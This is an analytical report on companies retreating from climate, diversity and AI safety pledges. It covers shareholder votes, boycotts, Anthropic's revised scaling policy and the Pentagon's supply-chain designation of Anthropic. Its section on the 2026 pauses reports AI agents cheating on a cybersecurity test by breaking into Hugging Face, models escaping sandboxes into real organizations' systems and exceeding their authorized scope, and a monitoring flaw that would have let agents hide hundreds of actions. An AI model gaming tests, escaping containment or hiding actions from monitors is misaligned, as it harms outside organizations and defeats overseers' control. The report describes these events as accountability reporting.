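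Activists who file anti-DEI proposals rarely expect to win. According to a report that Fortune quotes, they file them mainly to exert influence, and a proposal can do that by attracting publicity even if nearly everyone votes against it. Their requests have also softened. In 2025 many asked companies to consider abolishing DEI policies, while in 2026 several asked whether the programs earned a financial return. Perry and colleagues are unsure why, but one possibility is that many companies had already made the changes the activists wanted. Shareholders had given the activists almost no support, so companies must have had other reasons to retreat.

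### What investors thought of Florida's law

Share prices may show what investors think of DEI more directly than their votes do. In *Disagreeing on DEI*, Briscoe-Tran and Siegel (2025) studied Florida's Stop WOKE Act, which Governor Ron DeSantis announced on 15 December 2021. The law barred employers from requiring staff to attend training that promoted certain ideas about race and sex. Earlier state laws of this kind had applied only to public institutions, so the economists assume this one surprised investors.

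The study compared the abnormal returns of Florida companies with those of companies in other states, using a sample of 4,172. In the five trading days around the announcement, the Florida companies returned an average of 1.23 percentage points less, or about $65 million each. Estimates from different methods range from 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points. After a federal judge blocked the part of the law on workplace training in August 2022, the affected companies gained 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points relative to the others.

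The size of the initial fall depends on the comparison group:

| Florida companies compared with those based in | Difference in return (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All other states | −1.23 |
| Other Republican states | −0.74 |
| Democratic states | −1.42 |
| Six nearby coastal states | −0.73 |
| Distant coastal states such as Oregon | −1.80 |

Briscoe-Tran and Siegel think the gap was smaller because investors expected other Republican states to copy the law, so companies there lost value too. But bad economic news for the whole Southeast would also narrow the gap with neighboring states. The estimate for nearby states sometimes loses statistical significance when the economists control for other differences between companies. Their search for other news about Florida that week also leaves some doubt, because it includes a hurricane that struck in 2022.

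The later reversal is the best reason to believe the result. An unrelated event might have hurt Florida companies in December 2021, but it is unlikely that another helped them just when the judge blocked the law. However, the economists measured the reversal over eight trading days and the original fall over five. An earlier draft, Briscoe-Tran and Siegel's *Do investors value DEI?* (2025), used eight days for the announcement and found a similar range.

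The fall in value was concentrated in companies whose institutional investors tended to hold shares with high social ratings, while other affected companies gained value. Some investors therefore saw restrictions on DEI as harmful and others welcomed them. A board that dropped its program could expect some of its shareholders to approve.

### Whether dropping DEI hurt companies in 2025

Hanna Folsz, a political scientist at Stanford, and Jacob Grumbach, a public policy scholar at Berkeley, compared S&P 500 companies that kept their DEI commitments after Trump's January 2025 order with those that gave them up. Their paper, *Markets Do Not Punish Firms for Maintaining DEI*, came out on 14 August 2026, according to ESG Dive.

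Companies can rename a program and run it as before, which made it hard to tell which ones had kept their commitments. HR Dive reports that the researchers judged this from executives' statements, annual reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission, shareholder votes on DEI, and a database that tracks companies' policies. They then calculated abnormal returns relative to companies of the same size and industry, so that a good year for technology companies, for example, would not be mistaken for a reward for DEI.

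HRD's *Companies that kept DEI policies performed as well as those that pulled* reports that companies that kept DEI did better than those that dropped it in the first days after the order, but that the two groups performed about equally over the longer period. Grumbach's interview in HRD's *Turns out, keeping DEI didn't cost companies a thing* reports that the average effect on revenue was 0.00. In it, he argues that companies had room to keep their programs and that their fears did not come true.

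That conclusion may be too strong. Companies chose whether to keep DEI, and those with the most to lose from a dispute with the government had the best reason to drop it. The researchers told HR Brew they had worked hard to isolate cause and effect, but comparing companies of the same size and industry cannot fully correct for this. If each company made the choice that suited it, the two groups could perform equally well even though some of the companies that dropped DEI would have suffered by keeping it. The Justice Department also did not reach its first settlement until April 2026, so share prices in 2025 could not reflect what it revealed about the government's approach.

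Some of the measures are also weak. Annual reports and executives' statements mainly show how companies word their positions. Shareholder votes add little evidence, since virtually every anti-DEI proposal fails, whatever the company later does.

If keeping DEI cost companies nothing on average, the finding also implies that dropping it cost them nothing on average. Investors and customers may have punished individual companies, but they did not impose a general penalty that would have made other boards hesitate.

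### Target's boycott

Target is the best-known company to be penalized for retreating. After it ended its diversity goals in January 2025, Black churches and liberal shoppers began a boycott. HR Dive describes a campaign that was planned for 30 days and lasted about a year. Costco publicly defended its diversity policies at the same time, and Grumbach says some shoppers moved their spending there.

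Target's comparable sales, which exclude the effect of opening and closing stores, fell by 3.8 percent in the first quarter of its 2025 financial year. Its chief executive, Brian Cornell, cited the reaction to the diversity changes, along with falling consumer confidence and uncertainty about tariffs. Cornell had little reason to invent an explanation that reflected badly on his own decision, so the boycott probably contributed to the fall.

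It is hard to tell how much the boycott reduced Target's sales. Comparable sales had also fallen by 3.7 percent in the company's 2023 financial year, long before the boycott. Target depends more than Costco does on clothes and household goods, which people put off buying when they are short of money. According to Grumbach's interview, the shift in spending had no lasting effect on the two companies' share performance.

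The boycott also came too late to prevent Target's announcement, though it could punish the company and perhaps warn others.

Conservative boycotts have also had mixed results. Grumbach thinks only one, the 2023 boycott of Bud Light over a promotion with a transgender influencer, seriously hurt a company's sales. Taking part was easy because beer drinkers could buy a rival brand from the same shelf.

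### Depositors who left their banks

The clearest evidence on customers comes from *Some Don't Like it Hot* (Mazet-Sonilhac and Mésonnier, 2024), a study of how French households reacted when environmental groups criticized their banks for financing fossil fuels. The study uses monthly data on deposits at 100 banks across mainland France's 94 départements from 2010 to 2020.

The economists first gave each bank a score for bad climate publicity. A campaign counted for more if it was harsh, named the bank prominently and came from an influential group. They assumed that half the public forgets a campaign after six months, so one that added 1 point to the score in January would add 0.5 in July and 0.25 the following January. They then compared banks in the same département and month, allowing for the number of branches each had there.

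A bank whose score was one standard deviation worse, a fairly large but ordinary difference, had about 3.5 percent less in household current accounts, or roughly €9 million per bank in each département. Its housing loans were almost 6 percent lower, and it charged slightly lower interest on new ones, which suggests that fewer people wanted to borrow from it.

Most of the effect on deposits appeared only after February 2017, when banks had to start handling the paperwork for new customers moving their current accounts, at no charge. The rule did not cover savings accounts, where depositors' behavior changed less. In richer, better-educated and greener areas, some people had moved their money even before switching became easy. Many other depositors apparently disliked their bank's fossil fuel lending, but not enough to switch when they had to redirect their bills themselves.

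Campaigns about other environmental or social problems had no clear effect on deposits, and neither did praise for a bank's climate record. This makes depositors a poor source of support for a pledge itself, since they reacted to accusations about banks' actual lending.

Mazet-Sonilhac's French study, *Banks Under Pressure*, argues that pressure from depositors could offset banks' exits from climate alliances. It cites research that found a similar reaction among American depositors, with slower deposit growth at banks involved in the Dakota Access oil pipeline. But neither finding shows that a bank changed its lending in response. The large US banks also get much of their income from companies and investors, and the possible loss of some household deposits did not keep them in the Net-Zero Banking Alliance.

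### What employees could do

Employees can leave, discourage others from joining, complain publicly or sue. They matter most to a company when they are hard to replace. There is little evidence of how employees responded to the 2025 retreats, and The Business Times' account of Wall Street's climate pledges barely mentions them.

*The Limited Corporate Response to DEI Controversies*, by Larcker, McClure and colleagues, covers an earlier and somewhat different situation, about 1,300 public controversies over discrimination or inequality at US companies between 2008 and 2022. In the year after a controversy, the departure rate of employees the paper classes as diverse, based on sex and ethnicity, rose by 0.75 percentage points. These groups' share of new hires rose by 0.8 points, mostly in junior and back-office jobs. The new hires roughly replaced the people who left, so the companies' overall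 diversity barely changed.

Staff reacted, but the average company could absorb it. Companies changed their hiring more when a controversy got a lot of media coverage or hurt the share price, but not when the underlying problem was more serious. Employees may therefore have more influence when their complaints reach journalists or investors.

In one study, share prices fell by an average of 0.7 percent after a controversy over a company's treatment of minorities, then lagged by 2 to 3 percent a year for up to four years. Companies that substantially improved their diversity avoided the later losses, though they may have been better managed in other ways. A discrimination scandal also differs from quietly ending a mentoring program, and most of the cases predate the political campaign against DEI. The study shows that employees can respond to how a company treats minorities, but not how many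 left because of the 2025 cuts.

Employees who opposed diversity programs had a stronger financial incentive to act than those who supported them, because the False Claims Act rewards whistleblowers such as Lockheed Martin's Tim Booher. Employees who object to the end of a diversity program can sue only if the company has broken some other law, and they cannot expect a comparable reward.

Staff who run corporate social programs may have helped them survive under other names. *Corporate America's anti-woke retreat is reaching its limits* (Curran, 2026) cites a survey of 420 people who manage such programs. Of these, 78 percent said their organizations had continued the work as before, and 69 percent said their organizations had changed how they described it in public. At large companies, only 57 percent reported continuing as before. The survey covers charitable giving and volunteering as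 well as diversity, and the respondents have an interest in saying that their work survived. But their answers fit the changes in annual reports, where companies cut the wording much faster than they are known to have cut the work itself.

### Whether any constituency stopped a retreat

No shareholder vote, boycott or staff campaign described here clearly stopped a company whose management wanted to retreat. Costco and Apple kept their diversity programs, and their shareholders rejected anti-DEI proposals, but management at both companies already wanted to keep the programs. The votes gave those managements some protection. When Trump criticized Apple by name after its vote, its share price dipped for a day and then recovered.

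Successful deterrence would be hard to detect, however. A board that considered ending its program but kept it out of concern for customers' reactions would probably never announce this. Target's experience may have deterred other retailers from cutting their programs, but outsiders cannot know how many.

BlackRock's climate clients came closest to slowing a retreat. They controlled large sums, and BlackRock could meet their demands without applying them to other clients. French depositors each had less power, but once switching became easy, enough of them moved their money to make a measurable difference. Both groups could easily withdraw money from a particular company. Investors who only voted for a proposal had much less influence, because they kept their shares whether or not the company adopted it.

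Opponents of the pledges could put more pressure on companies than even people who could easily withdraw their money. Target's customers could reduce its sales by a few percent, but the federal government could cancel all of a contractor's government contracts. A company could also expect some shareholders to welcome a retreat, while the legal threat only pushed it to retreat. Grumbach does not expect many companies to restore the programs they dropped, even though his results suggest that keeping them would have cost little.

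## What has happened to AI safety pledges

AI developers have retreated in a different order from banks and federal contractors. They have kept signing joint promises, and their leaders still warn publicly about the dangers of AI. They have mainly retreated from targets, especially the promise to stop if safeguards were not ready. Yet in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work after their models broke into other organizations' systems.

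### Joint promises

Seven companies made the White House commitments of July 2023. Eight more, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but the companies' commitments stayed in place, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

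Staying in the White House commitments required very little of AI companies. The commitments came with no monitoring and no reporting deadline, so a company that lost interest could ignore them without having to leave. Members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, by contrast, had to report every year, and anyone could see who had resigned.

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. Each promised to publish a safety framework and, in the extreme case, not to develop or release a model whose risks it could not keep below its own thresholds. Anthropic had published the first such framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organization GovAI. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, in its *AI Safety Index* (2026),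 was still urging the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai to publish a full framework, although both had signed in Seoul.

In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and several other developers made another joint promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing to work with independent auditors or evaluators. They made this promise at Trump's White House, whereas the large US banks left their alliance as he was about to return to office.

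### How well companies kept the 2023 commitments

To check whether the 16 signatories had kept their eight commitments to the White House, Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports its models' limitations or has a program to detect insider threats. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, using only documents the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

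The average score was 52 percent. OpenAI had the highest, at 83 percent, and Apple the lowest, at 13 percent. (Other versions of the paper give the average as 53 or 54 percent, but the individual scores it lists average 52.5.)

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none met all three indicators. One passage in the paper gives the average as 22.9 percent, which must be a mistake, because the average would be only about 21 percent even if the other five companies had each met two indicators.

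A zero means that the researchers found no public proof, and a company may have good reasons not to publish how it guards its weights. Some of the companies develop few models of their own and have little to guard. The 17 percent is therefore a much better measure of how little outsiders can check than of how easily a thief could steal a model.

Other scores are too high. Companies averaged 92 percent on marking AI-generated audio and images, but half of them had no models that produce either and got the points automatically. The other eight averaged 84 percent. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any constructive step, even when the company also did something that undermined it. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child safety organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse.

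The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places, with an average of 74 percent. The other ten companies averaged about 40 percent. Joining may have helped, since the forum publishes guidance on carrying out such commitments. But its members are also the large developers, which publish more about their models and have more staff to write it up.

The scores cannot show whether the commitments changed anything, because Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed. Many of those companies would have tested their models for dangers anyway, and all 16 reported their models' capabilities, which also helps advertise the models. Sastry and colleagues were able to compare banks that had made a climate pledge with banks that had not, and found that they lent in much the same way.

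### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained the best-known target in AI safety. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards in place, or else pause training or delay the release until they were ready.

Anthropic called the sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. In May 2025 it activated ASL-3, which is mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. The ASL-3 safeguards include classifiers, which are separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, but people generally understood them to require protecting model weights from theft by governments.

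Version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February 2026, changed much of this.

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Anthropic pauses training or release | No commitment to pause |
| Security against theft by governments | Anthropic's own commitment, for more capable models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| ASL-3 safeguards | In force since May 2025 | Still in force, whatever competitors do |
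| Public safety goals | None beyond the required safeguards | A Frontier Safety Roadmap, with goals that are not binding |
| Assessment of overall risk | One early version, in May 2025 | A Risk Report every three to six months |

Anthropic also raised a capability threshold in its policy. The old policy applied stricter rules once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic then had to argue in writing that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new threshold is a model that can compress two years of AI progress into one. That requires a much more capable model, so its rules will apply later, and Anthropic no longer promises to make the written argument.

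Of the four layers, Anthropic gave up a target but kept its practice. Williams and Freund stress that it did not lower any safeguard already in place. It also softened some commitments into "industry-wide recommendations", much as banks had begun to write "ambition" instead of "target".

### The argument from competition

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

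These reasons rest on an argument about competitors. The danger from AI depends on what all developers do, so a company that stops alone may lose its lead to a less careful one. It would also lose some of its ability to do safety research and influence policy.

Suppose four developers are each about to release a model without adequate safeguards, and each release adds 1 percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe.

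| What the developers do | Total risk |
|---|---|
| All four release | 4% |
| One holds back, and the others are as careful as before | 3% |
| One holds back, and each of the other three releases becomes a third more dangerous | 4% |
| All four hold back | 0% |

In the third row, the company that held back has lost sales and achieved nothing. The argument depends on how much more dangerous other companies' releases become when a careful company drops out, and nobody has measured that. If the effect is small, the second row is more accurate and pausing alone still helps.

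Each of the four companies can also argue equally well that its own release adds little to an existing risk, even though together they create all of that risk. Williams and Freund note that the old policy already had this problem, because a company that is allowed to proceed when it adds little risk has an incentive to argue that it adds little.

The threshold model of the bank exits also applies to AI developers joining a pause. If each of four developers will pause only after the other three have, none will pause, even if all four would prefer that everyone did.

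Competition does not explain everything Anthropic did. Williams and Freund suggest several promises it could have made with little disadvantage, whatever its competitors did, such as a minimum budget for the work in its Roadmap or a rule that the board must approve the release of very capable models. They also argue that a company that blames a lack of collective action should campaign harder for regulation than Anthropic has.

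### Karnofsky's defense and the critics' reply

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and later led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he puts less weight on politics than the company's announcement does. He says it had been clear for some time that strong regulation was unlikely, and that the policy changed mainly because the old design had flaws.

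Karnofsky thinks one flaw was the assumption that a model would cross a clear line between safe and dangerous. Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a large controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks a company that paused in this "grey zone" would probably appear to be raising a false alarm.

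Karnofsky also thinks the pause commitment created bad incentives. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would reach the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to secure the weights against governments in that time without a pause, possibly for years. That gave Anthropic a strong incentive not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, and he felt that this was distorting its risk assessments.

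Karnofsky credits the old policy with one success. Anthropic made its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, and he doubts it would have done so without a written requirement that involved many departments. He concludes that targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable. Critics could instead cite the same example as evidence for binding requirements, since this one worked while Anthropic treated it as binding.

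Much of the criticism is about trust. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected the objections in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He prefers an open retreat to a quiet one, but he thinks Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company. In an earlier online discussion, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger had dismissed a critic who doubted that the policy was binding, saying that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Hubinger now says he meant that the policy stated the conditions clearly, not that Anthropic would never change them.

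The policy's text partly supports Anthropic, which had always kept the right to revise it. The original version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global disaster. Under the second version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a threshold without equivalent ones. Mowshowitz points out that version 3.0 goes further, because Anthropic may now be the first to cross a threshold without the safeguards it once considered necessary.

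The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving people the impression that it had made a binding commitment. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to drop it, but he wants the company held to account for having made the promise. Williams and Freund had never thought a pause was likely, and after a negative first reaction they came to see the new version fairly positively.

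Anthropic wrote that it wanted to restructure the policy before its models reached the higher levels. RBC and Scotiabank similarly dropped their 2030 climate targets four years before they were due. A company that drops a target early avoids breaking it, and outsiders can't learn whether the company would have met it.

### What other developers gave up

OpenAI had already made its safety requirements depend on its competitors. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, it may adjust them if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. The second version of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, had a similar clause, so OpenAI may have been following Anthropic's example.

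In 2018, after protests by its staff, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons. It removed that promise from its AI principles on 4 February 2025, the day before it told employees that it was ending its diversity goals. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also moved away from earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026, although Anthropic kept limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance that later brought it into conflict with the Pentagon.

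Dropping a weapons ban gives a company a new customer immediately, whereas a pause commitment doesn't restrict the company until a model reaches the threshold. The argument that a careful company must keep up with reckless ones is also a weaker reason to drop a weapons ban, because a developer can refuse military contracts and still train the best model in the world.

For the institute's July 2026 index, the broadest recent assessment, seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of the developers answered. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models approached certain danger levels.

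| Developer | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| xAI | D | F |

Anthropic kept its grade and first place in the index that criticized it for abandoning the pause commitment, partly because the index gives credit for openness about risks, which version 3.0 had increased. An overall grade can therefore hide the loss of a single important promise.

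Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, and that several panel members, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalizes companies that let the public download their models. The panel's views probably lowered the grades, but they matter less for the finding about pause commitments, because Anthropic and OpenAI published their changes.

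### The pauses of 2026

The index's evidence ends on 3 June 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had escaped from test environments meant to be sealed off and had entered the systems of real organizations, and several pauses followed.

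| 2026 | Company | What it stopped | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early August | OpenAI | Internal work on its new model, Astra, that did not meet stricter controls | It could not rule out that Astra had reached the highest level of cyber risk in its framework |
| August | OpenAI | Some training for two weeks, and its largest planned training run until 28 August | The break-in at Hugging Face |
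| August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests, and its riskier training environments for several weeks | The break-ins by Claude models |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models, until 1 October | A research model had gained limited access to the internet |
| September | OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests |

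The first entry comes from Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026, in Time magazine) linked the second pause to a model's escape from its sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and reported that OpenAI was also moving resources to safety work. OpenAI gave the dates in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic announced its own pause on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The training environments it paused are simulated tasks on which a model practices. Reuters reported the canceled release in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

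During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found, then resumed training with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It did not announce the restart until 23 October, three weeks later. The day before the announcement, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and Redwood Research, another safety group, published several weaknesses from an earlier review of OpenAI's systems. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

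### Pledges or incidents

Most of these pauses look like responses to incidents. Under the old pause commitments, a company was supposed to stop before an incident, when tests showed that a model was becoming too dangerous for its safeguards. In July and September, the companies stopped only after the models had got out. Anthropic had dropped its commitment six months before its own pause, so the commitment cannot have caused that pause.

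A company whose software has broken into another company's computers also has good reasons to stop besides its safety framework, and would probably do so without one. It could face lawsuits and prosecution, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the industry.

Astra is the best evidence that a pledge can have an effect. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development, not only before release, for any model at its highest risk level, Critical. In early August OpenAI said it could not rule out this level for Astra and stopped the work that lacked the stricter controls, roughly as the framework requires. But this was less than a month after the break-in at Hugging Face, and OpenAI might have reacted less cautiously to the same test results if the break-in had not happened.

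OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra also followed internal tests and probably cost the company sales. It is better evidence of restraint than a pause after a break-in, but the reports do not show whether the framework required the decision or executives thought the release too risky after the events of the summer.

The frameworks may have helped indirectly, even if no written threshold triggered any of the pauses. Karnofsky hoped they would push companies to build up safety staff and procedures. A company with monitoring teams and someone in charge of risk can find a problem and stop training faster than one without them.

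The pauses also show that competition does not make every unilateral pause impossible, since OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some work without an agreement that the others would stop too. But these pauses lasted days or weeks. Karnofsky was worried about one that might last years, and nothing that happened in 2026 tests whether a company would accept that. In April, Mowshowitz promised to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost, a standard that a few weeks without some training environments would hardly meet.

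### The promise to admit outside evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a new pledge to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same on 12 September.

Outside testers had usually seen only a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. An evaluator inside the company could also check whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model and how staff respond to warning signs. Apollo Research evaluates models and wanted this access, so it had an interest in making the argument, but the summer's incidents support the argument.

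The pledge goes well beyond what Anthropic had promised in February. Version 3.0 requires outside experts to review a Risk Report only in narrow circumstances, and Anthropic argued then that broader review was not feasible because no well-established organizations existed to do it. Less than eight months later, on 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. The company was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and the consulting firm Accenture.

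Six METR staff will have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. They will not see user data, legal material or details of the models' architecture. METR will publish its findings. Anthropic cannot forbid this, but it can ask METR to black out information in categories defined in advance. These terms are fairly strong, because defining the categories in advance makes it harder for Anthropic to have criticism removed after reading a report.

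Accenture's independence is more doubtful. It already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic will also pay for its evaluation work, as Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for a first phase of evaluations by the research organizations METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of evaluators but says the terms do not give them the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz thinks they may well satisfy the Accord, which is weaker than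 the pledge. He fears OpenAI is already retreating from the pledge, though he hopes the first phase will lead to fuller access.

Even if evaluators had full access, the companies would still decide how to respond to their findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators have too few resources or their findings carry little weight in decisions about new models. Neither company has promised to stop training if an evaluator tells it to. The September pledge gives outsiders a better chance of seeing a danger early, but it does not replace the promise to pause that Anthropic gave up in February.

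## What the federal government wants from AI developers

Federal officials pushed companies to give up climate and diversity pledges by supporting the states' antitrust case over climate initiatives and investigating companies' diversity programs. Their approach to AI developers has been less consistent. During 2026, the Pentagon tried to punish Anthropic for refusing two military uses of its models, and the Commerce Department forced two of the company's models offline after researchers got around a safeguard. In September, Trump signed a safety accord with Anthropic and five other companies.

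### The two uses Anthropic refused

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's model Claude in March 2025, and in July the company signed a contract worth up to $200 million. The administration's AI plan, published the same month, said the country "must aggressively adopt AI within its Armed Forces", as Inside Energy & Environment's *Trump Administration Issues AI Action Plan and Series of AI Executive Orders* (2025) reported. In September the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". The two sides also began discussing GenAI.mil, the military's platform for AI tools, but the talks ended without an agreement, according to UA.News' *Anthropic asks US appeals court to reconsider case over Pentagon decision*.

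Anthropic's court petition, described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, says that the company gave up all its restrictions during the negotiations except the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human making the decision. Anthropic argued that today's models were too unreliable to make such decisions. The Pentagon's position was that a private vendor could not tell it how to use technology it had acquired, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

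In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense needs. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), writing for the law firm Jones Walker, called the proposal probably the most expansive attempt to regulate AI in US history, because it would have forced a company to redesign its product's safeguards.

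On 27 February, Trump instead ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries, and required military contractors and suppliers to cut commercial ties with it.

Three days earlier, Anthropic had published the new policy that dropped its pause commitment. Dropping it did not meet any of the Pentagon's demands, which were about how the Pentagon could use Claude, even though the timing might suggest that the company was trying to placate the government.

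### Two designations and two court rulings

On 4 March, Hegseth sent Anthropic formal notices under two different laws. Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts, which reached opposite results.

| | First law (10 U.S.C. 3252) | Second law (41 U.S.C. 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
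| What decided the case | Why the government acted | What Anthropic's restrictions could do |
| Effect | The government cannot use this designation | The Pentagon can remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department |

In California, Judge Rita Lin had already temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. In August she ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it in public. An internal Pentagon memo had cited Anthropic's dealings with the press as a reason to raise the company's risk level. Lin also thought the government had been inconsistent, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. Days before calling Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had wanted to compel it to supply its technology, and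 officials later discussed working with the company on its Mythos model.

Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier rather than accept Anthropic's terms. The ruling therefore protects a company from retaliation for publicly defending its pledge, but not from losing the contract.

The appeals court judges in Washington said that they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, but that the law before them did not require a bad motive. In their reading, whether it applies depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic had acknowledged that it builds restrictions into Claude, and the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would use such restrictions to block work the department considered authorized and necessary.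 Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law meant, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

This second ruling could matter for safety pledges in general. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and Anthropic argues that the majority's reading could apply to almost any government contractor. The military would have little reason to object if a model refused to help make a biological weapon. But it carries out cyberattacks, so it could object to a safeguard that stops a model from writing code for one.

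On 13 October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider, either through the same three judges or the full court. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing by the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that had favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

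### What the refusal cost Anthropic

The contract was small for a company of Anthropic's size. In its February 2026 funding announcement, Anthropic said its revenue was running at $14 billion a year. Even if the Pentagon had paid the full $200 million in a single year, it would have been about 1.4 percent of that revenue.

The order to contractors was much more dangerous to Anthropic. A cloud provider or manufacturer that sells to the military might have had to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic warned that it could lose billions in business, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*. It had reason to stress the damage while it was suing, but the risk was real, since military contractors could have dropped Claude altogether to be safe.

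Anthropic could bear the cost partly because Lin's first ruling stopped the widest measures only four weeks after the order. The company also had many customers outside the government, and parts of the government still wanted its newest model. A company that depends on military contracts, such as Lockheed Martin, could not have taken the same risk.

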